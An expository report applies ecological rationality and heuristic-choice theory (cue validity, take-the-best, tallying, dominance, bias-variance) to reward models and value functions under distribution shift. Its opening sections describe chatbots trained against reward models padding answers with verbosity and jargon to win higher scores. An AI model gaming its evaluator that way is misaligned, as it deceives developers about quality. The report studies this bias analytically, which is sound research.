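# When learned value heuristics stop being ecologically rational under distribution shift

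## What are learned value heuristics and ecological rationality?

A learned value heuristic is a fast learned evaluation that stands in for a slower or unavailable judgement of how good something is. Developers use such heuristics to train and steer many AI systems. One example is a reward model, which is trained, usually on human comparisons, to score outputs or actions. Another is a value function, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. In this report, "learned evaluator" refers to both. Ecological rationality, an idea from psychology, is the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which someone uses it. Researchers judge that fit by how well the rule performs there.

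A reward model for a chatbot shows how learned value heuristics and ecological rationality connect. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Longer answers often cover more, so people pick the longer one more often than not, and the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. That works fairly well while new answers resemble the ones people compared. Then developers train the chatbot to score well, and it starts padding its answers. The reward model still gives longer answers higher scores, even though length no longer goes with quality.

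Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this preference with rewritten answers. In one example, ten words on the benefits of exercise became forty-one, with "muscular fortification" in place of stronger muscles. Preference models chose the verbose versions 60.1% of the time. Not every such choice is a mistake, since the longer sentence in the example also adds a detail or two, such as thirty minutes a day. The researchers also tested list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

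In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length separately from that of correctness. For each of a set of school maths problems, they kept one wrong answer (184 words on average) and one right answer (171 words) from a language model, then had the model pad the right answer to an average of 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the right answer at normal length, but reliably preferred it once it was padded. Because only right answers were padded, a reward model could pass this second test just by preferring longer answers. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and the models now scored padded answers lower, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long right one.

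Reward models are still commonly tested for length bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates them on two existing benchmarks for such biases and adds a third, drawn from real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

### Cues, criteria and three simple rules

The criterion is the unobserved quantity that an evaluation should track, here the quality of an answer. A cue is an observable feature that a rule uses to infer the criterion. Cues can be very simple. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, because each can affect a reward model's score.

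Cue validity is how often a cue points to the better of two options, among pairs on which it differs. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, writes it as

v = C / (C + W),

where C counts the correct inferences and W the wrong ones. Pairs on which the cue is the same for both options do not enter the count. The classic data come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, who asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Among pairs in which only one city had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger in 87% of cases. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but it separated only 2% of the pairs, so it was rarely any use.

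An invented example with two answers and three cues shows how rules can differ. A 1 means that the answer has the feature.

| Cue | Validity | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its working | 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses a list or headings | 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs past 300 words | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Take-the-best checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that differs between the options. Here the first cue differs, so the rule picks A without using the other two. Tallying gives every cue equal weight and counts those favoring each option, so B wins two to one. A linear rule multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results. With the weights in the table, A wins 3 to 2. If the two smaller weights were 2 instead of 1, B would win 4 to 3.

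Which choice is right depends on how often answers like A are really better than answers like B in the population both come from, which the table doesn't show. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's illustration contains the same kind of disagreement, with take-the-best picking one city and tallying picking the other by three cues to two.

In this literature, a heuristic is a strategy that ignores part of the information in order to decide faster, more frugally or more accurately than a more complex method would (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). Learned value heuristics are called heuristics more loosely, because of their function. A large neural network takes in the whole text of an answer, and whether its score depends on only a few cues in practice is an empirical question.

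### From Herbert Simon to a standard of success

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected to theories of choice that assumed people had unlimited knowledge and computing power. His alternative became known as bounded rationality, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now applies to a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour without perfect rationality. In a 1956 paper, Simon proposed that environments have properties that let an organism get by with simpler ways of choosing. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the abilities of the actor.

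For some time, few psychologists studied the second blade. Early exceptions, according to Hertwig and colleagues, were the studies that followed Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan's 1974 finding that a prediction formula with equal weights can, under some conditions, beat one with statistically fitted weights. The idea became a research programme in the 1990s. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best against tallying, multiple regression and other rules on the German cities, and it matched or beat all of them in speed and accuracy. Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin then extended the work to many rules and data sets. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) treat a heuristic as more ecologically rational the better it fits the structure of information in its environment. They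 intended their rules for artificial systems as well as for people.

The group judged rationality by a different standard from much of the psychology of its time. Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and many later researchers compared human judgement with the rules of logic and probability and treated deviations as errors. Todd and Gigerenzer call the standards used in such tests coherence criteria, because they measure whether judgements are consistent with one another. The two prefer correspondence criteria, such as accuracy and speed, which measure how well judgements work in the world.

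Gigerenzer also argues that incoherence may do people little harm. He cites a literature search by Arkes and colleagues (2016), which covered more than 100 studies of intransitive choice (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and found no demonstration that others could repeatedly exploit a person for such choices. Gigerenzer concedes that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless.

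Learned evaluators such as reward models are automatically coherent. A reward model gives every answer a single number, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. It therefore ranks any set of answers completely and consistently, whatever it has learned. The older model that Fein and colleagues tested was perfectly transitive even though it performed at chance on school maths. To find out whether a reward model's scores are any good, we have to compare them with the criterion in a stated environment.

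### How comparisons train a reward model

Training starts with recorded choices. A person sees a question with two answers and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of such pairs. They then usually fit the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, as in the table, the formula gives A a probability of 0.73.

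Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to how improbable the choice looked beforehand. In the example, the size of the push is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B.

Now let r be linear, so that r(A) is the sum of A's cues, each multiplied by a weight. Writing aᵢ and bᵢ for the values of cue i and wᵢ for its weight,

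r(A) − r(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when this sum is above zero, which is exactly when a linear rule with the same weights picks A. The sigmoid therefore affects how confident the prediction is, but not which answer is preferred. A linear reward model is thus a linear rule in the psychologists' sense and, like take-the-best and tallying, is used to choose the better of two options. Because they share this task, called paired comparison, results about heuristics can carry over to linear reward models.

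When a score depends on a single cue, the cue's validity determines its learned weight. Suppose the only cue is whether an answer has list formatting, with weight w. Among pairs that differ on this cue, people chose the formatted answer in a fraction v of cases. The recorded choices are most probable when sigmoid(w) = v, which gives w = log(v / (1 − v)). In a sample of 2,500 examples from the training data of widely used reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer had structure, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the corresponding pairs. Treated as the only cue, structure would get a weight of about 0.64 and jargon about 0.18.

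The second weight is small but positive. A model with only that cue would always rank the jargon-laden answer first, although people preferred it barely more than half the time. Choosing the top-scoring answer thus turns a slight tendency in the data into a rule without exceptions. In a real reward model, other cues can outweigh this one, but when two answers are otherwise alike, the model will still rank the one with more jargon first.

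This picture differs from practice in two ways. First, the validities above measure how well cues agree with people's choices. A census gives the true populations of cities, but for answers we have only a hurried annotator's choice as a proxy for quality, so a cue can predict that choice without predicting quality at all. Second, the formula assumes that each answer has one fixed score behind people's choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that decades of experiments have found people violating the strong consistency that classical models of choice assume.

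The second gap is that a modern reward model is a language model with a scoring layer on top, and its score is not a weighted sum of features that anyone can list. The algebra is exact when r is linear. When r is nonlinear, the task is still paired comparison, but a theorem about linear rules applies only to the extent that r behaves like a linear rule.

### What a value function estimates

A reward model scores what is in front of it. A value function also counts what comes later. Suppose that an agent has two steps left and must choose a door. The left door pays 1 and opens onto a room where the next step pays 4. The right door pays 3 and opens onto a room where the next step pays nothing. The value of going left is 1 + 4 = 5, and the value of going right is 3 + 0 = 3, so left is better although it pays less at first. (Many systems count later rewards at a discount. At 0.9 per step, left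 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.)

The agent has to learn these values from experience. A common method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for an action towards the sum of the reward just received and the current estimate for what comes next. If all estimates start at 0 and each update moves the estimate all the way to that sum, the estimate for "left" after the agent's first trip through the left door is 1 + 0 = 1, because the agent has not yet learned the room's value. One step later the estimate for the room becomes 4, and after a second trip the estimate for "left" reaches 1 + 4 = 5. An agent that had tried each door only once would wrongly prefer the right door, because its estimate would be 3 and the left door's would be 1.

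Choosing between doors by their values is again a paired comparison in which the door with the higher value is chosen. But a value function learns from rewards and doesn't need a record of anyone's choices. Results about which option a rule picks therefore apply to both reward models and value functions, while the Bradley-Terry account of where the weights come from applies only to reward models.

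Value functions matter most when an agent plans, because the agent uses its learned estimate to judge whether a plan is promising and receives the true reward only after the plan has run. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on reward in AI systems, adds that training tends to make the value function approximate the true reward, but that the two diverge outside the situations seen in training. Inventive plans lead the agent into such unfamiliar situations.

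### Distribution shift and systematic error

An environment, in the sense used here, is the population of cases a rule meets, together with the statistical relations between cues and criterion. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases an evaluator was trained on and those it is used on. Textbooks separate three kinds, with x for the input and y for the outcome:

- The inputs change: P(x) moves while P(y given x) stays put, as when users begin to ask about law instead of cooking and the marks of a good answer remain the same.
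- The relation between input and outcome changes: P(y given x) moves, as when length stops indicating quality.
- The outcome frequencies change: P(y) moves while P(x given y) stays put, as when a stronger chatbot gives good answers more often but its good and bad answers look as they did before.

The kind of shift can depend on how finely one describes the input. For example, when answers become padded and x is the full text, the relation between x and quality stays the same, because each text is as good as before and padding only makes some texts more common. But if x is only the answer's length, the relation changes. An evaluator that relies on length therefore faces a changed relation, even when an engineer with the full texts would report that it is the same. Ecological rationality describes environments in terms of the cues a rule uses, so it captures the change that affects that rule.

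Errors under a distribution shift can be random or systematic. Random errors favour no particular kind of answer, even when they are so frequent that the evaluator picks the better answer only half the time and is useless. Systematic errors have a consistent direction, so the evaluator picks the worse answer more often than chance. A majority vote can correct the errors of many noisy raters if those errors are independent, but it cannot correct many reward models that all score longer answers higher, because the combined vote has the same bias.

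Systematic error also depends on the population of cases. In an environment where length has a validity of 0.60, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right for 60% of the pairs that differ in length, but wrong for every pair in which the longer answer is worse. If a shift makes those pairs more common, the same rule becomes less accurate, and it does worse than chance once they exceed half of the pairs that differ in length.

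### Where the two literatures already meet

Several lines of work come close to joining these subjects. The closest on value functions is *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (2016), by Özgür Şimşek and colleagues. It found that a player can usually choose well without knowing a high-scoring evaluation function, because of dominance (one placement is at least as good as another on every feature and better on some) and related structures. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) describes these as regularities that learning algorithms can exploit. Both papers concern how a task's structure makes choice easy, and neither examines what happens to a trained value function when that structure changes.

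Cousins and colleagues learn people's own heuristics from paired comparisons. Their model first edits each feature, for instance by reducing "number of dependents" to whether a patient has any, and then combines the edited features by a fixed rule, such as tallying or the Bradley-Terry formula. On decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, it was at least as accurate as earlier models. They aimed to describe the people who supply the comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also draws on Gigerenzer's work to argue for better models of human choice.

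Other authors want AI systems to use heuristics by design. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a toolbox of heuristics that an AI system would use to approximate the agreements rational parties would reach, trading effort against accuracy. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) explicitly bases an assistive agent on ecological rationality, and the agent's methods include tallying.

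No published work appears to treat a trained reward model or value function as a heuristic and use ecological rationality to predict which changes of environment will make it systematically wrong. Applying ecological rationality to these models is therefore an inference, and there is a serious reason to doubt that it will transfer smoothly. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Hertwig and colleagues quote, argued that simple rules do well where nothing in the environment responds to them: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Judging a German city's size by whether it has a football team meets this condition, because cities do not acquire teams in order to look large. Most results on heuristics come from environments of this kind, but a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores changes its answers in response to those scores.

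Each prediction that rests on such an inference needs a label. "Tested" means that researchers have made the relevant change in an experiment and measured whether the evaluator erred in the predicted direction. "Partly tested" means that experiments cover only part of the prediction, or a similar case. "Untested" means that only the argument supports the prediction so far.

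## When does a simple rule choose as well as a full weighing of the evidence?

With dᵢ short for the difference aᵢ − bᵢ, a linear rule picks option A over option B when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0.

The choice depends only on the sign of this sum, so doubling every weight changes no choices, and neither do many less regular changes to the weights. For a large share of pairs, one can work out the sign while knowing much less than the exact weights. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) reviews three structures that make this possible (dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights) and then looks for them in real data.

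The two kinds of simple rule that matter here are tallying and the lexicographic rule. A lexicographic rule goes through the cues in a fixed order and decides by the first one that differs between the options, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule that orders cues by validity. The theorems assume that cues are ordered by the size of their weights instead, so they cover take-the-best only where the two orders agree.

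### Dominance

Option A dominates option B if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Suppose the three cues in the invented example (showing the working, using headings, running past 300 words) all count in an answer's favour. An answer that shows its working and runs past 300 words then dominates one that only runs past 300 words. The differences on the three cues are 1, 0 and 0, so the first answer has the higher weighted sum under any set of positive weights.

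When one option dominates the others, tallying and a lexicographic rule with its cues in any order both pick the same option as the linear rule. To spot dominance, a person needs to know only the signs of the weights, which show whether each feature counts for or against an option.

### Cumulative dominance

Many pairs involve a trade-off, so that neither option dominates. Knowing the order of the weights can still settle the choice. Number the cues so that each weight is smaller than the one before it, and rewrite the weighted sum using running totals of the differences. With three cues,

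w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives back the left. The new multipliers (w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃) are all positive, because the weights are positive and descending. So if no running total is negative and at least one is positive, the whole sum is positive. In that case A cumulatively dominates B.

Şimşek's example compares two piles of American coins.

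| Coin | Value | Pile A | Pile B | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | $1.00 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifty cents | $0.50 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Ten cents | $0.10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Pile A does not dominate pile B, because B has more fifty-cent coins. But every running total is positive, so pile A must be worth more. Pile A is worth $8.20 and pile B is worth $5.60, and the difference is 0.50 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 2.60. A visitor who knew only the order of the coins' values would also conclude that pile A is worth more.

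Both simple rules work on such pairs. The first nonzero difference is also the first nonzero running total, so it favours A, and the lexicographic rule picks A. Tallying uses the sum of all the differences, which is the last running total, so it either picks A or finds a tie.

Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, also prove the converse. If a running total is negative after the second cue, for example, B is the better option under weights of ½, ½ and 0, which are in a permissible order. Cumulative dominance therefore picks out exactly the pairs for which the order of the weights is enough to identify the better option. They give the example of a hiring committee whose members agree on which qualities matter most but not on how much more they matter. If one candidate cumulatively dominates the others, the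 committee can choose that candidate without agreeing on exact weights.

The two answers in the earlier example fall outside this class. Their differences are 1, −1 and −1, so the running totals are 1, 0 and −1. That is why raising the two smaller weights could reverse the choice without changing the order of the weights.

### Noncompensatory weights

A lexicographic rule can choose as well as a full weighing, even when later cues oppose the first one that differs, if the weights fall steeply enough. Suppose every cue is binary and each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. If two options differ on the first cue, the other three can contribute at most 0.875 against a lead of 1, so they cannot overturn it. The same holds if the first difference comes at a later cue. Comparing two binary numbers works the same way, since the first digit that differs settles which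 is larger.

Weights are noncompensatory when later features cannot make up for a deficit on an earlier one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that the lexicographic rule always agrees with the linear rule when the weights have this property. Tallying does not always agree, because it would choose an option with the last three features over an option with only the first.

Applying the lexicographic rule requires only the signs and order of the weights, but knowing that it will choose as well as a full weighing requires some knowledge of their sizes. The guarantee also depends on the cues being binary. With numeric cues, a later difference can be large enough to outweigh an earlier one. For example, a pile with one more dollar coin but three fewer fifty-cent coins than another is worth 50 cents less.

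### How common the structures are

Simple rules often do well in tests, and dominance is the obvious candidate for an explanation. Baucells and colleagues show that it is not enough. In the simpler of their two models, each option has each feature with the same probability, independently of its other features. For two options and a probability of one half, the model gives these chances that one option dominates or cumulatively dominates the other (counting identical options as well):

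| Number of cues | Dominance | Cumulative dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |

Dominance becomes rare as the number of cues grows, because a single cue favoring the other option rules it out. Cumulative dominance can still hold if an advantage on earlier cues is large enough to offset that cue. Both are more common when good features tend to occur together. The researchers left negatively correlated features for later work.

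They also derive a limit on the loss from a lexicographic choice when cumulative dominance fails. For example, the options might be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with weights that add up to 1. The lexicographic rule picks the first option, which at worst loses one third of a point, when the three weights are equal. Tallying picks the second option, which loses 0.96 if the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. So when the order of the weights is right but their sizes are unknown, following the first cue is safer for this pair.

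Şimşek examined how closely real environments resemble these models, using 51 datasets from fields such as biology, medicine, economics and sport. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. The task was to say which of two objects had the higher value on some criterion. Şimşek fitted the linear rules by regularised regression, which shrinks the weights to limit overfitting, and never included the objects being compared in the fitting. Şimşek also made a second version of each dataset by splitting numeric cues at the median to make them binary. The medians across datasets were as follows.

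| | Numeric cues | Binary cues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with dominance | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Share of pairs with cumulative dominance | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Share of pairs where the first differing cue agrees with the linear rule | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of the lexicographic rule, relative to the linear rule | 96% | 100% |

Cumulative dominance alone explains much of this. A person who picked the cumulatively dominant option when there was one, and tossed a coin when there wasn't, would reach a median of 93% of the linear rule's accuracy with numeric cues and 99% with binary cues.

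Noncompensatory weights were rare. On average, 17% of the linear rules fitted to binary data had them, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did. Choosing by the first differing cue still nearly always gave the same answer as the linear rule. Later cues can reverse that choice only when enough of them favor the other option, which happens in few pairs.

In some datasets, the simple rules did much worse than the medians suggest. In one numeric dataset, the lexicographic rule reached only 51% of the linear rule's accuracy. No linear rule in the study was right more than 98% of the time, so the lexicographic rule can have done no better than chance there. The binary results also make the simple rules look slightly better than they are. Splitting cues at the median discards information, and the linear rule's average accuracy fell from 79% to 74%, which partly explains why it became easier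 to match.

Şimşek took the lexicographic rule's cue order and cue directions from the fitted linear rule. A heuristic that has to learn these on its own might do worse, and Şimşek concludes only that simple rules can succeed in natural environments. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested heuristics directly on 56 real datasets against methods such as random forests and support vector machines. On average, the heuristics were a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, but on many datasets they were the most accurate for at least part of the learning curve.

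### Weights, choice sets and error

When simple rules disagree with one another, the better one depends on how the environment weights the cues, which options are available and how much error there is. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) examined all three in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*. They began with the eight possible combinations of three binary cues, which make 28 pairs, and assumed that a weighted sum determines exactly which option is better. In 19 pairs, one option dominates. Knowing the order of the weights is enough to decide another eight. The remaining pair is (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1), the pattern of the two answers in the invented example.

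Three yes-or-no cues give 28 pairs of different options. If the first cue's weight exceeds the other two combined, take-the-best gets all 28 right. Tallying averages 86%, because it has to guess on six ties and gets one pair wrong, the one where the first cue favors one option and the other two favor the other. If the first weight is smaller than the other two combined, take-the-best misses that pair and falls to 96%, while tallying rises to 89%. A hybrid that tallies first and breaks ties with take-the-best then makes no errors.

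Take-the-best needs the right cue order to choose as well as a full weighing of the evidence. Completely reversing the order cuts its accuracy from 100% to 71% in the environment that suits it best, well below the accuracy of tallying, which uses no order. Most of the loss comes from misplacing the most important cue, since swapping only the other two leaves accuracy at 93%.

The choice set can matter as much as the weights. Hogarth and Karelaia constructed a set of 16 options that included two copies of (1, 0, 0) and six of (0, 1, 1), and again made the first weight smaller than the other two combined. Take-the-best was right on 80% of pairs and tallying on 83%. About half of take-the-best's errors came from pairs of identical options, where every rule has to guess. The rest came from the 12 pairs of (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1), all of which it got wrong.

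That error is systematic, and it arises without any change in the cues. The weights have the same order, and each combination of features is worth the same as before. Only the mix of options has changed. Textbooks would classify this as a change in the inputs alone, yet it is enough to reverse the ranking of two rules.

Random error shrinks the differences in performance between rules. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated four-cue environments in which such error partly determined which option was better. They estimated the cues' validities from half of the options and then tested the rules on choices among the rest. These are the results for noncompensatory weights.

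| Noise | Take-the-best | Tallying | Dominance, otherwise guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| Medium | 62% | 60% | 57% |
| Large | 49% | 50% | 47% |

Noise makes the outcomes harder to predict and the cue order harder to learn. Without noise, the most important cue had the highest estimated validity in every sample. This fell to 54% of samples with medium noise and 33% with large noise.

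The last column is a useful check on claims for any particular heuristic. In 20 real datasets, Hogarth and Karelaia found that about two thirds of pairs involved either dominance or identical options, so all the rules would necessarily perform equally well on them. Choosing by dominance and otherwise guessing was right 68% of the time on new pairs. Take-the-best and the other rules beat that by only three or four percentage points. A simple rule may therefore score highly mainly because the pairs were easy.

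Correlation between cues can also decide which rule wins. In a second paper, Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, compare using only the best cue with giving all cues equal weight. They measure each cue by its correlation with the criterion. With k cues on a common scale, the best cue alone does better when

r₁ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) > 1 / √(k(1 + (k − 1)c)),

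where rᵢ is the correlation of cue i with the criterion and c is the average correlation between cues. Suppose that three cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 with the criterion, so that the left side is 0.5. If the cues are uncorrelated with one another, the right side is 0.58 and equal weighting wins. If their average correlation is 0.5, the right side is 0.41 and the single cue wins.

For normally distributed variables, their formulas convert these correlations into percentages. Relying on the single cue picks the better option about 70% of the time in both environments, because the other cues don't affect the choice. Equal weighting drops from about 74% to 66%. The weaker two cues now largely repeat the first cue's information, so averaging them in dilutes it. Each cue alone is still as informative as before, so checking the cues one at a time against the criterion would not reveal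 the change.

According to *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, a linear model takes more mental effort than a heuristic, but a heuristic requires knowing where to use it.

### What a shift can take away

Nearly all of these results concern agreement with a linear rule, or with a criterion that is itself a weighted sum. Simple rules can also have an advantage when training data are scarce, but that is a separate matter. When researchers used real data, they fitted and tested their rules on cases from the same dataset, and none of the experiments fitted a rule in one environment and then used it in another. The results do show what each choice depends on, and a shift can change any of those things.

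Suppose a linear reward model has the right weights for its training environment and keeps them after the true weights change. If one option dominates the other, the model still picks the better one as long as every cue keeps its sign. If there is only cumulative dominance, the cues must also keep their order of importance. For any other pair, a change in the sizes of the weights alone can make the old choice wrong.

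On average, Şimşek found dominance in 25% of pairs with numeric cues, only cumulative dominance in another 33%, and neither in 42%. With binary cues, the shares were 51%, 36% and 13%. These shares describe the original populations, and a shift in the options can also change them.

A change of sign is the most serious case, because even an answer that dominates on every feature can then be the worse one. Suppose that two answers both show their working, and one of them also has headings and runs past 300 words. A reward model that learned positive weights for all three features will prefer the longer answer, as will tallying, take-the-best and every other linear rule with positive weights. If headings and length now usually indicate padding, all of these rules will tend to be wrong on such pairs. Because they all make the same choice, a developer who compared them would find perfect agreement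 and could not detect the error that way.

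## Why can ignoring information improve prediction, and does the benefit survive a changed environment?

When a weighted sum determines which of two options is better, no rule can beat a linear rule with the correct weights. But someone has to estimate those weights from a limited sample, and the errors will depend on which cases the sample happens to include. A rule that requires fewer estimates leaves less room for these errors.

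Psychologists long assumed that simple rules save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that this trade-off often does not hold. Their slogan, "less is more", means that past a certain point extra information or computation makes predictions worse, even when it takes no effort. It does not mean that using less information is always better.

### Bias, variance and noise

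Suppose that researchers draw many training samples of the same size from one population and fit the same kind of model to each. For any new case, the fitted models will give somewhat different predictions. Bias is the gap between their average prediction and the true value. Variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. For squared error,

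expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias in this statistical sense is systematic error, which shifts predictions in the same direction whichever sample the model learned from, whereas error from variance changes direction from sample to sample.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the formula with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials can bend more often, so they fit the sampled days more closely, but the error on other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose. To measure bias and variance separately, they invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3. Curves of degree 3 or higher had no bias there, but their variance grew with the degree. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape.

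### Why small samples favour simple rules

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared rules on 20 real data sets, fitting each rule to half of the objects and testing it on pairs from the other half. With binary cues, regression was right on 68% of pairs, tallying on 69% and take-the-best on 71%. With the original numeric cues, regression and take-the-best tied at 76%. Regression had fitted the training half better than tallying did, so its slightly lower accuracy on new pairs came from overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the sample.

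In *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (2010), Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig reran the contest on 19 of these environments, with training sets of only two to ten objects instead of half of each data set. They repeated each simulation 5,000 times. Tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, and take-the-best with numeric cues was the most accurate method with three to ten. With seven objects, take-the-best reached 74%, close to the 76% it reached with half of each data set. Regression with numeric cues overtook a rule that checks cues in random order only with six objects, and tallying only with nine.

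A few training objects are not enough to identify the best cues. With two to eight, take-the-best usually had all three of the most valid cues in the wrong position. How closely the estimated cue order matched the true one had little to do with accuracy (the correlation never exceeded 0.2). Accuracy depended more on whether the rule had the direction, or sign, of each cue right. With two training objects, the number of correct directions correlated with accuracy at 0.6 to 0.7. Directions are also easy to learn, and the rule got a cue's direction right about 60% of the time with two training objects and about 80% with ten.

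Katsikopoulos and colleagues then asked people for their intuitions about cue directions in ten of the environments. In most of them, take-the-best did as well with these intuitions as it would be expected to do after learning from half of the objects. Cue order still matters somewhat, since checking cues in random order did clearly worse than take-the-best, but the main thing a simple rule needs to learn from a small sample is whether each cue is positively or negatively related to the quantity being predicted.

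### How much of "less is more" holds up

Early studies mostly compared heuristics with linear methods. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, compared take-the-best with stronger methods on the German cities task: a small neural network, a decision-tree program and two models that base their answer for a new pair on its similarity to stored pairs. Take-the-best performed best when training data were scarce and nearly as well as the others when data were plentiful. The scores were so similar that the researchers considered the task a poor way to distinguish the methods.

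They also questioned the value of frugality. Looking up one cue at a time is quick if a mind or machine can only do one thing at a time, but a network that processes all cues in parallel gains no speed by ignoring some of them. This applies directly to neural-network reward models, for which ignoring information would be worthwhile only if it improved accuracy.

Chater and colleagues tested every method on all pairs of cities, including the pairs it had trained on, which rewarded memorising and so favoured the complex methods. When Henry Brighton reran the comparison in 2006 with separate test cases, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. An analysis of 20 data sets showed that this result was typical.

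Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" variant that re-estimates each cue's validity after accounting for the cues already checked. They traced take-the-best's advantage to its omission of this step. The greedy variant uses more information and fits training data better, yet on the German cities it predicted only about as well as the complex methods. But which version predicts better depends on the environment. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights, the greedy variant predicted better, although take-the-best has no bias there. Take-the-best predicted better in another, where every cue was as closely related to the criterion as possible but some cues separated more pairs than others. In both cases, nearly all of the difference came from variance.

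Structures such as dominance and noncompensatory weights therefore explain only part of a simple rule's success. They ensure that the rule has no more bias than a complex model, but it also needs lower variance to predict better. According to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, heuristics often have little or no more bias than complex models in real environments, so variance usually determines which predicts better.

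A more fundamental objection is that the losing methods were badly tuned. Ordinary regression relies on the data alone, whether the sample has ten cases or ten thousand. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, which is a distribution of weights considered plausible in advance, and the data then move the estimates away from it. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love proved that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of such methods as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

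The proof for tallying fixes the sign of each weight in advance and gives its size a prior shaped like half of a bell curve, with width η. When η is large, the data dominate and the result is close to ordinary regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the data have less influence, and the estimated size of every weight approaches the mean of its prior, which is about 0.8η. The weights are then tiny but equal in size, so the rule picks the same options as tallying. A second model, with a prior that suppresses information about how cues correlate, becomes take-the-best in the same way.

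Parpart and colleagues tested priors across the full range of strengths on the 20 data sets, using 10, 20 and (where the data allowed) 115 training comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best every time. They conclude that discarding information is never the best policy, and that heuristics succeed because a strong prior happens to suit many environments.

Their result is limited in practice because the best strength is visible in the test results, but someone who has only the training data must still find it. The researchers also gave the first model the correct cue directions, and even ordinary regression then beat tallying. This suggests that regression usually loses on small samples because it gets some signs wrong, which agrees with what Katsikopoulos and colleagues found.

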